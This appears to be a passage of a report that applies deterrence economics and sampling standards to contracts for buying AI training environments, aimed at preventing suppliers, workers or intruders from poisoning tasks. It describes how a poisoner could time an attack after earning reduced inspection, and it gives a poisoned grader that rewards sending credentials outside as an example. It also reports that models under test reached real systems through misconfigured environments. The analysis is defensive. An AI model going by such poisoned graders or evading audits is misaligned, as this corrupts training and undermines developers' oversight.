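*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine mostly transfers it, so an authority can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. A developer might hope to do the same with a small audit and a large contractual penalty.

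Rearranging the deterrence condition for an attacker who gains B from success gives the smallest sufficient loss:

L ≥ B(1 − p)/p

To deter a poison that audits have a 5 percent chance of catching, the loss if caught must be 19 times the gain if undetected (0.95/0.05). If a poison is worth $1 million to the attacker, the supplier must stand to lose $19 million.

A small supplier can't pay that. Some contracts that Barber and Denain heard of were worth only $300,000 to $500,000. A supplier paid $500,000 a quarter receives $2 million a year. If that is the most it can lose, an audit with a 5 percent chance of detecting an attack deters it only from attacks worth less than about $105,000. A 50 percent chance would deter attacks worth up to $2 million. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest of the penalty. Anthropic requires at least $1 million of general liability cover per occurrence, but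 that policy covers harms such as bodily injury and property damage, and insurers don't normally pay for a policyholder's own deliberate wrongdoing.

Losing future business can cost a supplier more than any fine, but a firm that expects to close in a year has little future business to lose. ChinaTalk reports that new data companies appear constantly and that an environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have reason to sell it quickly to as many customers as they can.

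Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party knows how a project turned out and the other must pay to find out. In his basic case, the best contract resembles a loan, where the investor checks only if the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full. This works because the borrower has to hand over money to avoid the check. A supplier hands over nothing when it certifies its tasks as clean, so a developer can't accept the certificate in place of an audit.

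Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that random checks are generally better than guaranteed ones, and that a party who is checked and found honest should receive a reward. The reward matters a good deal when a supplier has little money to lose, because losing a bonus deters as much as paying a fine of the same size. Suppose a poison is worth $100,000 to a supplier and the chance of detection is 5 percent. The supplier must stand to lose $1.9 million to be deterred, but it can lose only $1 million. The developer could make up the difference by offering a $900,000 bonus for passing an audit. If it fully audits one delivery in 20 and reviewers miss nothing, the bonus costs an average of $45,000 per delivery. If reviewers recognise only half of poisoned deliveries, the developer has to audit one delivery in ten to keep detection at 5 percent,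 and the average cost doubles.

A real supplier might dislike having its pay depend on chance, and a reviewer whose verdict is worth $900,000 is a target for bribery. A smaller bonus with a higher detection rate seems more practical.

### The supplier, its workers and intruders

A penalty in the contract deters the supplier if the supplier has enough to lose. It doesn't apply to a worker who poisons tasks without the supplier's knowledge, or to an outsider who breaks into the supplier's systems, because neither signed the contract with the developer.

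Workers may have little to lose. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, relaying 404 Media's reporting, describes projects with more than 10,000 contractors and pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. Firms remove contractors caught using AI, which the rules forbid. A removed contractor who loses three months of full-time work at $50 an hour gives up $26,000. At 5 percent detection, the threat of that loss deters only bribes below about $1,400. Criminal penalties might add to the loss, but a worker in another country may not fear them.

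An anonymous contractor who has trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. The contractor was rating answers, not building environments, and described no plan to instil any particular behaviour. Still, this is a reported case of someone in the supply chain deliberately providing bad data, and a penalty on the firm would not have fallen on that person.

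The penalty can give the firm a reason to guard against its own workers and intruders. Anthropic's agreement makes the supplier responsible for the acts of its employees and subcontractors. But the incentive is weak if audits are unlikely to catch a poison. Suppose better access controls would cut the yearly chance that an intruder alters tasks from 4 percent to 1 percent, and the firm would owe $2 million if the developer found out. If audits have a 5 percent chance of catching the change, the controls save the firm an expected $3,000 a year in penalties. At 50 percent, they save $30,000.

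A developer can require suppliers to have specific controls, which an inspector can verify without finding a poisoned task. OpenAI's 2025 terms require suppliers to link every privileged action to a named individual, review who has access at least quarterly, and review code before release. These terms are aimed at data theft and faulty software, so a developer buying environments would also want to require a second person's approval for every change to a task or grader.

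Mercor's breach in the LiteLLM attack shows that a firm can lose business because of outsiders. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta paused its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and the breach affected more than 40,000 people and led to a class action. Such losses probably give data firms more reason to protect their systems than a capped damages clause does.

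### Proving intent

The heaviest penalties usually depend on intent. In Anthropic's agreement, for example, fraud removes the liability cap, but the developer would have to show that the supplier deceived it. The developer will often be unable to do so, because natural defects are common in training tasks and a poisoned file may look like careless work.

It could instead make the penalty apply whatever the intent, but then false accusations weaken deterrence, as they do in an inspection game. If an honest supplier that is wrongly accused, with probability α, pays the same penalty as a guilty one, the loss needed for deterrence becomes

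L ≥ B(1 − p)/(p − α)

If an audit has a 5 percent chance of catching a poison and a 1 percent chance (α) of wrongly penalizing an honest supplier, the penalty must be about 24 times the gain from poisoning to deter it, compared with 19 times if α were zero. If a sample contains 30 natural defects and reviewers mistake one in 1,000 such defects for sabotage, α is about 3 percent and the penalty must be about 48 times the gain. Once α reaches 5 percent, no penalty deters poisoning, because a supplier is as likely to be penalized for honest work as for a poison.

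A workable contract would probably set separate conditions for rejecting a lot and for penalizing the supplier further. The developer could reject the lot and hold payment whenever reviewers find one of a short list of problems, such as a grader that rewards sending credentials to an outside address, no matter who put it there. The supplier would then get a chance to explain, using its edit records. To claim damages beyond the price or end the relationship, the developer would need evidence that someone at the firm acted deliberately or ignored the security rules. An honest supplier would still lose some money when a worker betrays it, so it would still have a reason to guard against that.

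### A clean record and lighter inspection

Under the ISO 2859 standards for factory sampling, inspectors adjust how strictly they inspect based on a producer's record. In the 1999 edition of the main standard, they move from normal to tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and return to normal after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting deliveries until the producer improves. After a run of good lots, typically 10 to 15, they may move to reduced inspection if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees. Reduced inspection ends if one lot fails.

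For lots of 2,000 items and an acceptable quality level of 0.1 percent, a lot passes under the standard only if its sample has no defects. The table shows the chance that each sample includes at least one of the 20 poisoned tasks in the example, if reviewers recognise every poison they read.

| Inspection | Tasks read out of 2,000 | Chance of catching one of 20 poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 200 | 88% |
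| Normal | 125 | 73% |
| Reduced | 50 | 40% |

A supplier can deliver 15 clean lots, qualify for reduced inspection and then plant the poison. The rules are public, so it knows when to do this. Skip-lot inspection would make the poison even harder to catch, because some lots would not be inspected at all.

The record is also weaker evidence than it looks. In fifteen clean lots, reviewers checked 1,875 of 30,000 tasks and found no poison. By the rule of three, that is compatible with up to 48 poisoned tasks already delivered. The record also covers only the firm's past work, which is no evidence about a newly hired contractor or a recent intruder, and the attack may come from either.

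Reduced inspection still makes sense for natural defects, where a supplier's past performance is a fair guide. The developer could check fewer tasks for quality when a supplier has a good record, while keeping the same minimum sample for sabotage whatever the record. It should move to tightened inspection after a security incident or a change of ownership at the supplier, without waiting for lots to fail.

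### Problems found later

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached real organisations' systems during hacking tests run with Irregular. Irregular is the firm whose misconfigured environments let Claude onto the internet. In one test, it had used an invented company name that matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to human error in its background check. It reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular has promised to document each test's setup with customers and to recheck every environment before each run.

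These were tests, not training environments, and nobody has suggested sabotage, but they show how a fault at one supplier can affect several buyers, none of whom can see the others' records. An October 2026 commentary in SC Media argues that contracts for AI testing should change as a result. It proposes that suppliers keep a dated record of the environment version and network settings behind every run. Without such records, it warns, a supplier has to reconstruct the history by hand after logs have expired. Under the proposal, a supplier that finds a serious defect in a system used for a customer's runs would have to notify that customer, even if the defect came to light during another customer's test. The customer would also have the right to have its past runs checked against the faulty configuration.

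This proposal comes from one writer, and there is no evidence yet that buyers have adopted it. It would transfer well to purchased training environments. If a supplier found that a dismissed worker had altered tasks, it could tell each developer which versions were affected, and the developer could look up which models were trained on them.

A supplier will use a disclosure clause only if reporting a poison costs less than staying silent. Suppose a supplier finds a poison that an employee planted in an earlier delivery, and the penalty is $2 million. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of finding the poison itself, silence has an expected cost of $100,000. Reporting saves the supplier money only if it costs less than that, so a contract that charges $2 million either way gives it a strong reason to keep quiet. The developer should charge much less for a prompt report, perhaps only the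 cost of replacing the tasks, and keep the full penalty for poisons it finds itself. Disclosure shouldn't be free, because the supplier would then lose almost nothing when its own controls failed.

Anthropic was lenient with Irregular, at least in public. It found the first three incidents on 24 July, told Irregular on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither company had known that the machines had internet access. Anthropic wrote that it was following a blameless approach and treating the fixes as if they were its own responsibility, and it promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. That seems sensible for an honest mistake, but the same leniency towards a supplier that had hidden the fault would reward concealment.

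Confidentiality terms can also keep a warning from reaching other buyers. Anthropic's agreement forbids suppliers to name it as a customer for marketing, or to make public statements about the agreement without approval. OpenAI's 2026 terms forbid subcontractors to tell third parties about an incident involving OpenAI's confidential data unless OpenAI directs it or the law requires it. Two developers that bought the same poisoned environment may therefore never learn about each other, and the supplier may not be free to tell them. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made environments for license, which several developers could hold at once. A contract for such a product could allow the supplier to warn every holder about the affected version without naming the customer that found the fault.
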